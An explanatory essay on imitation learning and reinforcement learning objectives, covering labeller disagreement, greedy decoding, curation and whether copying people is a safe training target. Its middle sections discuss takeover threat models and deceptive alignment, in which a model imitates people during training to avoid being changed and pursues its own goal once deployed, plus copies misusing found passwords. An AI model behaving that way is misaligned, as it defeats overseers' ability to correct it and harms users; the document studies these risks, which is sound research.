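In reinforcement learning, the objective is usually the average score of the answers the model generates. Suppose the plunger scores 0.9, the snake 1.0 and the toxic mixture −5. Any probability on the plunger or the mixture lowers the average, so the optimum is to recommend the snake every time, even though only a quarter of labellers did. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse onto the best answer would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. They accept that some tasks may need only the best answer, but note that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty.

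The two objectives therefore need different checks. For the score, the main check is that no unwanted answer ranks highest, and the 5% of labellers who recommended the mixture have no direct influence. For imitation, every answer counts in proportion to its frequency.

Stiennon and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges gave a perfect overall mark to 23% of the human-written summaries used as examples, 20% of those from a model fine-tuned on such examples and 45% of those from a model trained on a learned score. A model that imitated the human writers exactly would have received a perfect mark about 23% of the time, so the fine-tuned model could gain little from imitating them better. Part of the other model's advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human ones about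 65% of the time.

To keep the model from exploiting a scorer's mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The penalty is β times the KL divergence of the model from a reference model, which is often the fine-tuned one. Korbak and colleagues give the resulting optimum, which is a distribution again:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

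Here r is the score. If the reference model copies the labellers and β is 1, the optimal model gives A 71.7% of the time, B 28.3% of the time, and C about once in 7,000 answers. Lowering β to 0.01 makes it give B more than 99.9% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, that the penalty only opposes this pressure, and that developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

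This optimum has the same form as the one for weighted examples, with exp(r/β) as the weight. Fan shows that fine-tuning on the reference model's answers with these weights has the same target as maximising the penalised score. Someone judging a dataset weighted this way has to examine the scores as well as the answers, because a high enough score can make a rare answer the most common one at the optimum.

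## Is copying people a safe and sufficient target?

A model at the training optimum gives each answer as often as the labellers do. Whether that is desirable depends on the standard. The lowest standard is that the model not cause a catastrophe. A higher one is that it try to help, which is roughly what Hubinger's definition of outer alignment requires. The highest is that its answers be right.

A model that imitates its labellers perfectly will copy their faults, even if the labellers are harmless or well-meaning. For example, a contractor who praises a weak essay to get through the queue faster endangers nobody, but isn't trying to help the writer. A nurse who learned a drug's dose before the guidance changed is trying to help, but gives the wrong number.

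### Would a copy of a person cause a catastrophe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced model trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A model that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes the model towards accurate imitation, Cohen and Hutter expect anyone who predicts such an outcome to justify every step leading to it.

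The first premise is weaker evidence than it looks. One reader who accepted the conclusion objected that people have never taken over the world simply because they couldn't, so their record doesn't show what they would do if they could. Another replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they have enough to rule anyone, and that a good imitator would too. An imitator also copies the limits of human ability, since it produces only plans that a person might produce. To that extent, the model is safe because its abilities are limited, and many fast copies may not have the same limits. The second premise doesn't depend on ability, but it is still a prediction about a position nobody has held.

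Cohen and Hutter go on to answer six arguments that imitation could be deadly. David Krueger's argument relies on the fewest exotic assumptions. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), he reasons that imitating human decisions should produce "a good approximation of the process by which human judgments arise", which involves planning. But we "shouldn't expect to learn exactly the correct process", so imitation "might produce an AI which implements an unaligned planning process". Such a process could be dangerous because acquiring resources and avoiding interference help with almost any long-term goal. His example is a model that imitates a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but learns the planning without the limit.

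Cohen and Hutter answer a bolder version of this argument, which says that doing a task optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a person would. The model will therefore probably learn the optimal way, which typically involves taking control of humanity. They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model would be oddly cumbersome if it treated people as human planners in most contexts and as optimal planners in a few. They add that no one has ever conquered the world just to make sure a task gets done, so even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an optimal planner.

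This reply is convincing for a model that has learned its data well, but Krueger was concerned with what happens earlier in training. He suggested that a neural network might suddenly learn to plan and learn only later how people restrict their planning, leaving a dangerous period in between. When a commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argued that a good enough discriminator could tell a scheming imitator from a person, Krueger answered that he didn't expect researchers to achieve indistinguishable imitation on a deadline. He was also unsure how much his argument mattered, and noted that small mistakes in copying might be harmless. Even if he is right, he is describing a model that has missed the optimum, because a model that matches people on every input plans no further ahead than they do.

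Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made another of the six arguments. He argues that a model that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere, and the part that has it may conclude that controlling humans is the best means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan that something else has to carry out. A routine might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless someone sends them. If the model is connected to an email account, its output does get sent. But an optimally trained model would output the email the labeller would have sent, so the danger depends on the labeller's aims.

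The most debated of the six is *deceptive alignment*. In this scenario the model contains an agent with its own goal, which imitates people during training so that training won't alter it, then pursues the goal once deployed. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- Accurate imitation doesn't require the agent to believe that it will persist after the next training step or that its outputs affect the outside world. It has never observed such effects, so a simpler picture, in which only the current computation exists, fits its experience equally well.
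- During training the agent's only useful job is to approve the output of whatever part of the model does the imitating. "A rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the agent with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use.

The first reply seems weaker for language models, because their training data includes many descriptions of how developers train and deploy such models. A model could learn these facts without applying them to its own outputs, but learning them makes that easier. Cohen and Hutter say the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the model's architecture. Either way, deceptive alignment is an objection to training rather than to the target, for the reason Finnveden gave about malign priors.

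Cohen and Hutter make the stronger argument about the target itself, but their conclusion is only about extinction. People commit fraud, write malware and flatter one another into bad decisions, and a model could do all of this while imitating somebody extremely well.

The argument also assumes that the labellers are people. Models wrote most of the answers in *Olmo 3*'s reasoning data, and past human behaviour is poor evidence of what a perfect copy of DeepSeek R1 would do. R1 was trained partly by reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a far greater extinction risk than imitators do.

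The conclusion also doesn't carry over to a model that developers train further. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that the usual KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the reference is an imitative model that works as a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. The imitative model can fail as a restraint in this way even if it is safe to use by itself.

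### A tree of people trying to help

Hubinger aims at the second standard in his argument for imitative amplification, in which a model learns to copy a person who can consult that model. The person keeps working with improved versions of the model, and in the ideal limit the process settles at what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people. The person at the top receives the question and can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

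Hubinger finds this reassuring because the tree consists entirely of people, and developers can choose those people and tell them what to do. If the people are trying to help and they do all the problem-solving, the tree's answers should also be attempts to help. By contrast, the answer that people would rate highest may be one that tricks them.

Ordinary fine-tuning is the simplest case, a tree with one person in it. If the labellers are trying to help on every prompt, a model that matches them gives the answers of people trying to help, so imitation can meet the second standard at its optimum. But developers can easily ask for something slightly different from what they want, as OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first shows.

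The behaviour of a large tree of people is harder to infer from its members. Companies, crowds and governments often do things that no single member would have chosen. If each person who passes on a finding accidentally drops its caveat one time in ten, the caveat survives ten handovers only about 35% of the time.

Hubinger mentions a related danger, *memetic selection*, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading rather than because people have judged them well. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt one person, who then passes it to the rest. The same could happen among many copies of a fine-tuned model that read and act on one another's messages.

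Hubinger proposes instructing the people carefully, for example by forbidding them to run arbitrary computer programs. A critic pointed out that this makes alignment trivial if we ignore what the tree can still do, since a tree told to answer only simple arithmetic questions is perfectly safe but nearly useless. Hubinger accepted the point, and he thinks a carefully instructed tree is more likely to fall behind other AI systems than to be misaligned. He may be right, but a developer under commercial pressure can help the tree catch up by loosening the instructions, which could make it less safe.

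### Many fast copies in an unfamiliar position

People who write training demonstrations know that their actions have no real consequences, so they may be less careful than usual. For example, a contractor demonstrating how an assistant should move money between accounts may skip a check that they would always make at their own bank. A model that imitated the contractor perfectly would also skip the check in deployment, when it moves real money.

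Copying people can also be unsafe because a model may act far more often than the people it imitates. Suppose one labeller in a thousand would use a password they found in a file to look around. If forty labellers each came across such a file once, there would be about a 4% chance of recording any misuse, so the dataset would probably look clean. A model that matched the underlying distribution would misuse the password once in every thousand opportunities. If its copies came across a million such files a day, there would be a thousand misuses a day, perhaps more than anyone could investigate. Similar arithmetic applies to a minimum standard such as refusing to help build a weapon. Even if very few labellers would help, a model that matched their rate might help too often if it had a billion users.

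People also behave well partly because others are watching, because they might lose their jobs, and because one person can do only so much in a day. On prompts the labellers answered, an exact copy of them keeps the restraint that these pressures produced, even though the pressures are gone. But a prompt might tell the model that it is one of 10,000 copies, running at ten times human speed, with nobody checking until morning. No labeller has been in that position, so they could only guess what they would do, and people are often wrong about how they would behave with power.

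### Biases that helpful people share

Choosing well-meaning labellers doesn't keep cognitive biases out of a dataset. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a test in which reward models were trained on data with three biased responses and one unbiased response to each question. Reward models that assumed a fixed level of human rationality learned to predict the biased responses, and were correct about 2% of the time on one set of questions and 9–10% on another. A method that adjusted the assumed rationality for each question reached 68% and 49%. A perfect imitator of the same responses would do better than the standard reward models, because it would give the unbiased response a quarter of the time, but the rest of its answers would still be biased.

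In practice, the labellers aren't the only source of bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models that had different pretraining but were fine-tuned on the same instructions. If the instructions caused the biases, the models should have ended up with similar ones. It found that the biases came mainly from pretraining, though fine-tuning altered them. At the population optimum, pretraining would make no difference on any prompt the labellers could have received. A bias left over from pretraining therefore means that the model either hasn't matched the labellers or is answering prompts the data don't cover, so better labellers alone may not remove it.

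*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that models copy human biases even from text that explicitly calls them biases, so scientific studies of human error could make models more prone to the same errors. If that is correct, curators should be wary of examples that describe a mistake at length in order to condemn it.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studies errors that a model makes because it has learned its data well. It defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 (the answer is 152,643) because it had failed to learn multiplication, and better training should help. But when it answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, it was repeating something people believe, and a model that predicted web text more accurately might repeat it more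 often.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging it to be truthful, avoided falsehoods on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about reflected light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Because the test used greedy decoding, a model would repeat a myth every time if the myth was the most likely continuation.

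The questions were biased against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had tried many of them on it and thrown out those it consistently got right. Some of its failures may therefore have come from odd phrasing rather than from myths. However, larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconceptions, which is evidence against that explanation.

The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance on a new version with two answers per question. Even models with only pretraining seemed to improve with scale. They still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training, including reinforcement learning, made models more truthful. The creators added that this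 training had not made models perfectly truthful.

These scores need some caution. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that compares two answers without the question, using six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, mostly because true answers to questions about myths often contain a "no" or a "not". They then trained other classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers and tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. One based on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, well below chance. After they removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern from its training data, it scored 45.0%. Training on examples that debunk myths can evidently teach a model to favor answers that sound like debunking.

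A curated dataset can be a better target than web text, which was the target in 2021, but a model that imitates it still can't do better than its labellers, even setting aside their disagreements. The human participant in the TruthfulQA study gave false answers to 6% of the questions, and Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these came from haste. A perfect copy of that participant would be wrong equally often, and would repeat the hasty mistakes however much time it had. Even perfect imitation meets the third standard only on questions where the labellers' answers, after curation, are always right. That may be achievable for arithmetic or for code with thorough tests, but not for subjects in which sincere people hold false beliefs.

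Autism is one such subject. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that language models repeat myths about autism more than people do, so some falsehoods persist despite the better benchmark scores. Many of the people surveyed also believed myths, with 15.2% agreeing that autistic people have no empathy and 35.0% that they can't keep up with school. If a developer recruited labellers from this group and they wrote what they believed, a model that imitated them perfectly would repeat the myth about school in about a third of its answers on that question. Hiring more labellers from the same group would make the estimate of that fraction more precise but wouldn't reduce it. Having specialists correct the answers would change what the model is trained to imitate.

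## Labellers who disagree: what the optimum inherits

Most fine-tuning datasets have many authors. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and developers now often combine answers from several models. When the authors disagree, a model with the lowest possible loss reproduces their average, which may not resemble any one author.

### An average that nobody follows

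Suppose labeller i writes a fraction c_i of the examples, meets prompt x with probability ρ_i(x), and gives answer y with probability π_i(y|x). A randomly chosen example then pairs x with y with probability Σ c_i ρ_i(x) π_i(y|x), and has x as its prompt with probability Σ c_i ρ_i(x). Dividing one by the other gives the pool's distribution of answers to x. The population optimum matches that distribution:

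$$\pi^*(y|x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,\pi_i(y|x),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{c_i\,\rho_i(x)}{\sum_j c_j\,\rho_j(x)}$$

The weight w_i(x) is labeller i's share of the examples with prompt x. Prompts seldom repeat exactly, so in practice each labeller's influence depends on their share of similar prompts.

Labellers may disagree about borderline requests, such as how to get into the locked phone of a relative who has died. Suppose half the labellers are strict and refuse such requests 90% of the time, while the other half are lenient and refuse 20% of the time. If both groups see the same number of these requests, the optimum refuses 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of the time, a rate that matches no labeller's.

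That figure also depends on who gets which prompts, even if no labeller changes their mind. If a manager sends 80% of these requests to strict labellers, the optimum refuses 76% of the time. If labellers choose from a common queue and the strict ones skip half of these requests, their share of the answers falls to a third and the optimum refuses 43% of the time.

Designers might approve of both groups of labellers and still dislike the model that imitates them. Each answer comes from a labeller who was trying to help, so the objective may meet Hubinger's standard. But two users with the same problem can get opposite answers by chance, which neither group would have chosen as a policy.

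### Guessing who is writing

The average applies to a prompt with no history. If one labeller writes all the assistant's replies in a training conversation, the earlier replies are evidence about what sort of labeller wrote them, and a model at the optimum uses that evidence to predict the next reply.

Before any reply, strict and lenient labellers are equally likely. A strict labeller refuses the first request with probability 0.9 and a lenient one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the labeller is strict after a refusal is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The probability of refusing the next such request is therefore 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

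| Replies so far to requests of this kind | Chance that the labeller is strict | Chance of refusing the next one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| One refusal | 82% | 77% |
| One compliance | 11% | 28% |
| Two refusals | 95% | 87% |
| Two compliances | 2% | 21% |

In deployment there is no labeller to identify, and the first reply is a random draw from the model. A user who is refused by chance then gets a stricter assistant for the rest of the conversation. A user who regenerates the first reply up to three times has an 83% chance of getting it to comply at least once, and can continue from that reply with an assistant that refuses only 28% of the time. If developers instead had a different, randomly chosen labeller write each reply, the history would carry no information and the refusal rate would stay at 55%.

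Writing style can also identify a labeller. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgement. After the researchers removed much of the influence of the sentences, a classifier picked the right author 57.3% of the time from one judgement and 96.4% of the time from the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's contractors wrote most of their own prompts, so even an opening message could suggest who had written it. A user who wrote like a strict contractor could then get more refusals.

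The same inference makes bad answers cluster. Suppose a careless labeller writes 2% of the data and gives a bad answer one time in five, while everyone else does so once in 10,000. Over a million opening queries, the optimum gives about 4,100 bad answers, 4,000 of them from imitating the careless labeller. After one bad answer in a conversation, the probability that the labeller is the careless one rises from 2% to about 98%, and nearly one in five of the following answers is bad. Removing that labeller's work from the dataset would cut the total to about 100 per million.

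### Slips, standing differences and shared mistakes

Suppose 30% of the recorded answers to a question are wrong. Every labeller might slip 30% of the time, or 30% of them might hold a false belief and always get it wrong. In both cases the optimum gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, at least on an opening question. More time or a second look reduces slips but won't correct a fixed false belief.

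Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these causes with a method from survey research. They split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the labeller, and passing conditions such as fatigue. They illustrate this with two people who each check some claims twice:

- One of them says correctly that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then gets it wrong on the second attempt. This is a slip.
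- One of them is right both times about vitamin D and fractures, and the other is wrong both times, because only one has medical expertise.
- Both are wrong in the same way about whether a study proves that coffee cures depression. Asking them again would not reveal the mistake.

For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues also allow each labeller to have their own correct answer. One person may always call a remark offensive and another always call it harmless without either making a mistake. The strict and lenient labellers differ in this way, and extra training on the instructions would help only if the designers first decided who was right.

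They applied the method to a dataset in which four people judged 500 pairs of sentences and reviewed the pooled judgements two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the log-odds of error varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between labellers and 0.22 between trials. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of unambiguous ones, but Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity partly from the labelling patterns, so the association is partly circular.

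The result reversed when an error meant a judgement that the labeller later rejected. Almost no variation remained between items, while the standard deviation between labellers rose to 1.19. A labeller one standard deviation above average had more than three times the average odds of rejecting their own judgements. Four labellers are too few to estimate this precisely, but the reversal shows that the apparent cause of disagreement can depend on whose answer counts as correct.

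Chew and colleagues propose a test for whether a task has one truth or several. People judge whether each other's labels are valid, and a statistical model divides the variation in their judgements among items, authors, judges and particular pairs of people. If the items account for most of the variation, a single truth is plausible. If some pairs consistently accept each other's reasoning while others don't, the labellers are probably applying different standards. The test needs several people to review each item, but most fine-tuning datasets have only one answer per prompt. It also can't detect a false belief that everyone shares, because there is no disagreement to analyse.

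### Greedy decoding takes a vote

Whoever runs a model can usually set its *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour more probable tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding turns a model that has matched the pool into something close to a majority vote.

Consider yes-or-no questions and three labellers, each of whom holds a false belief about 30% of them, independently of the others. Sampling from their average gives a wrong answer 30% of the time. Greedy decoding is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong:

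$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$$

With eleven such labellers, the error rate falls to 7.8%. If their errors are random slips rather than mistaken beliefs, each labeller answers every question correctly 70% of the time. With unlimited examples, the right answer is then always the most common one, so greedy decoding is never wrong.

Taking the majority answer amplifies mistakes that most labellers share. If 60% of labellers believe a myth, a model that imitates them will repeat it 60% of the time with sampling and every time with greedy decoding.

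Greedy decoding also removes minority views. In the phone example, a 55% chance of refusing becomes a certainty, so the assistant is stricter than even the strict labellers. A small change in staffing can then reverse the assistant's behaviour. It would always refuse if strict labellers wrote 43% of the answers to such requests, but always comply if they wrote 42%.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so for longer answers it may not produce the most popular answer. Suppose 40% of labellers write "Use a plunger", 35% write "Try a drain snake" and 25% write "Try baking soda". Greedy decoding starts with "Try", because 60% of the answers do, and continues with "a drain snake", the more common of the two endings, even though more labellers recommended the plunger.

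### Chess models that outplay their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that samples from the average of its labellers' answer distributions can't do better than the best labeller, provided every labeller is equally likely to answer each prompt. The model's average score is then the average of the labellers' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Sampling at a lower temperature can beat the best labeller, and the paper also proves that whenever greedy decoding does so, every sufficiently low temperature does too.

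They tested this by training three models of 50 million parameters to predict the text of public games from the chess site Lichess. The first model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The text included the moves and results but not the board, the rules or the ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine.

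At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games played by the model capped at 1000, near-greedy decoding raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose the engine's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time with near-greedy decoding, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that weak players make scattered blunders, which a vote removes.

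In a blog post of the same name, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the process to a novice who plays whichever move an auditorium of weak players shouts loudest. They also describe an earlier model, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and played at about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. Players rated up to 1500 chose less varied moves on average than the weaker groups. But the comparison covered only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left out most of the middle game. Stronger players may also agree more because they find the right move more often, so less variety doesn't by itself show that they share mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

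Zhang and colleagues say that voting removes errors, and that its successes are no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. The near-greedy player is also no longer an exact imitator, which matters to someone judging a dataset. A perfect copy still can't beat its labellers, but the deployed system may be better or worse than that copy, depending on how the labellers' errors overlap.

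In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the vote with invented facts. They simulated 100 labellers who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the labellers wrote. Greedy decoding gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 stayed close to 20%. About 20 correct votes per fact were enough to win because the wrong votes were scattered across different answers.

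They also dropped the assumption that everyone is equally likely to answer each prompt. For a model that samples from the average to outperform both of two labellers, a and b, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(w_a(x)-w_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where r is a labeller's expected score on prompt x. Whoever is better on a topic must, on the whole, also write more about it.

For example, a doctor and a lawyer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. With half the questions in each field, both average 70%. If each writes half the answers in each field, the optimum also scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, it scores 86% at the same temperature. If each instead writes 90% of the answers in the other's field, it scores 54%.

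In the simulations, labellers who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model, as long as there were enough of them and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Assigning tasks carefully therefore works even where a vote would fail, but the developer has to know who is good at what.

A model that gives a weak labeller's answer may still have the knowledge to give a better one. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as input and predicts that player's move. The study used positions where Maia-2 blundered at low rating settings but found the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts from the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy hardly varied with the rating. Retraining only the output layer raised best-move accuracy at the lowest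 ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. Because Maia-2 already found these moves at its highest setting, the retraining recovered knowledge rather than adding it. If language models behave similarly, further training could quickly undo a weakness copied from labellers.

### Models make the same mistakes

A vote among several models works well only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer who replaces weak models with strong ones therefore gets fewer errors, but the whole pool will share a larger proportion of the remaining errors.

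*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help holds only in comparison with the best model. If a developer built a dataset on these questions with equal shares from all 15 models, sampling from the optimum would score 74.6%, the average of the models' scores, and greedy decoding would score about 84.3%. Using only the best model's answers would give 90.5%. Voting is most useful to a developer who doesn't know which model is best.

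### Learning whom to trust

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, try to find the reliable labellers during training, using only a record of who wrote each label. REALM treats each label as either the model's own answer or a random guess:

$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Here K is the number of possible labels, P_θ(y | x) is the model's probability for label y, and β_i is labeller i's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together. When a labeller's answers look like guesses, β_i falls and their labels have less influence. When every β_i is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss.

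Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four text-classification datasets with labels from real people. They chose the labellers who agreed most and least with the reference answers, so the pools were more uneven than usual. On the three datasets where labellers differed widely, REALM beat the strongest alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On a personal-attack detection task with one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model scored 92.4% with REALM and 84.7% without it. The same model scored 96.3% when trained on the reference answers. On the fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

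REALM was also tested with three simulated labellers, one right 90% of the time and two right 10%. Across five question sets, it raised the largest model's average accuracy from 47.1% to 64.4%. Much of this gain came from one set with two options per question, where a labeller who is right 10% of the time is consistently wrong rather than guessing. Without that set, the average gain falls from 17 points to 9.

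The estimated reliabilities ranked the labellers correctly, but the values were less accurate. On tasks with three or more options, labellers who were right half the time received estimates from 0.33 to 0.82. On the two-option task, even good labellers received estimates below 0.5.

REALM has no outside standard of truth, so it can mistake a minority for bad labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers always choose one option and 40% always choose the other. The loss is about 0.28 nats if the model follows the majority and treats the minority as guessers, and 0.42 nats if it does the reverse. REALM's optimum therefore follows the majority even when the majority is wrong. Similarly, if labellers differed in values and most were lenient, REALM would rate the strict ones as unreliable.

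The method also needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't yet apply to free-form answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 780 million parameters. Their main version gives each labeller a single reliability value for all prompts, but the doctor and the lawyer would each need at least two. An extension of REALM allows a separate value for each task.

### Training on the whole spread

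When several people have labelled the same item, developers can train on the majority label, on all the labels in proportion, or on one label drawn at random. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that the last two methods have the same expected loss, because averaging −log q(y) over random draws gives the same sum as weighting it by each label's share. Training on one answer per prompt can therefore target the pool's average, provided that the person who answers is chosen at random.

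They compared the options on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled, scoring each model by its average loss against the full distribution of people's labels (lower is better). Random draws scored 0.505, the full spread 0.510 and the majority label 0.728. Accuracy hardly differed, at 87.0%, 86.9% and 85.7% respectively, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of what is lost by training on the majority label. With only five labels per photograph, random draws did somewhat better than the full spread, though this result comes from only five training runs.

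The random draws worked partly because training drew a fresh label on each pass through the data. Keeping each draw for 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669. Fine-tuning datasets usually have only one recorded answer per prompt, so a model can learn how much people disagree only by comparing similar prompts.

Collecting more labels per item helps, but how many a developer needs depends on the purpose. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examined judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. About 10 labellers per item gave most of the improvement in matching the distribution of labels, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found a similar benefit from using the full spread of labels for newly relabelled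 images, mainly those people disagreed about.

The gains from training on labellers' disagreement can be small on social questions. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied labels of sexism in Arabic comments. Training on the spread of labels, or on individual labellers, had more effect on which comments the models matched people on than on how closely they matched overall. The models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at identifying contested comments.

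Developers can also model each labeller separately. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added parameters for each of their four labellers on that person's judgements and explanations. This imitated the individuals better than showing a model examples of their work. They then trained each model to prefer its own labeller's response to another labeller's valid response to the same item, which made the imitations more recognisable. Separate models avoid averaging the labellers' judgements, but somebody has to choose whose model answers the user.

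### Which spread to keep, and who decides

There is no good reason to preserve the answers of the 5% of labellers who recommended mixing bleach with acid. The case for preserving disagreement is much stronger when labellers differ over values. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should treat such variation as valuable in itself. They cite evidence that labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They acknowledge that legitimate differences are still hard to tell from errors. A developer who tries to separate the two has to decide which views are legitimate.

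A model can also reproduce the labellers' spread of views without representing the public. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank compare recruiting labellers to running a survey, and recommend defining the target population, setting quotas for different groups and reweighting the results if necessary. In the phone example, if only 30% of the intended users shared the strict view, reweighting the labellers to match would lower the refusal rate from 55% to 41%. Greedy decoding would switch from always refusing to always complying. Outsiders can rarely check these weights, because since 2022 the developers of major models have almost entirely stopped reporting who their labellers are.

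Even a representative spread of answers may do little for an individual user, who sees only one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions. An assistant could explain why people disagree about unlocking a dead relative's phone and then say what it will do. If every labeller simply refused or complied, averaging their answers won't produce that response, so someone has to write it.

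Developers can also leave the choice to an automatic search. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) combines several classifiers with a setting that either preserves or suppresses disagreement among them, and uses held-out data to pick the setting from a search over 50 configurations. This can improve the match to the developer's labels, but it can't determine whether the right people supplied them or whether a minority view should be preserved. A customer may also override the developer's decision, since setting the temperature to zero can turn a 55% refusal rate into 100%.

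## What curation does to the target

A curator, who may be a person or a program, usually selects which of the labellers' answers to use for training. An optimal model imitates the selected answers, so the curator's judgement becomes part of the objective.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that labellers answer prompt x with y before any curation, and let a(x,y) be the chance that the curator accepts that answer. This chance acts as a weight on the answer. As with any such weight, an optimal model matches the labellers' distribution multiplied by it and rescaled to sum to one:

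$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{p(y|x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'|x)\,a(x,y')}$$

In the blocked-drain example, 70% of labellers recommended a plunger (A), 25% a drain snake (B) and 5% a toxic mixture (C). A careful curator might accept A and B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. A curator who knows less chemistry might find C persuasive and accept it 95% of the time, but accept A and B only 60% of the time.

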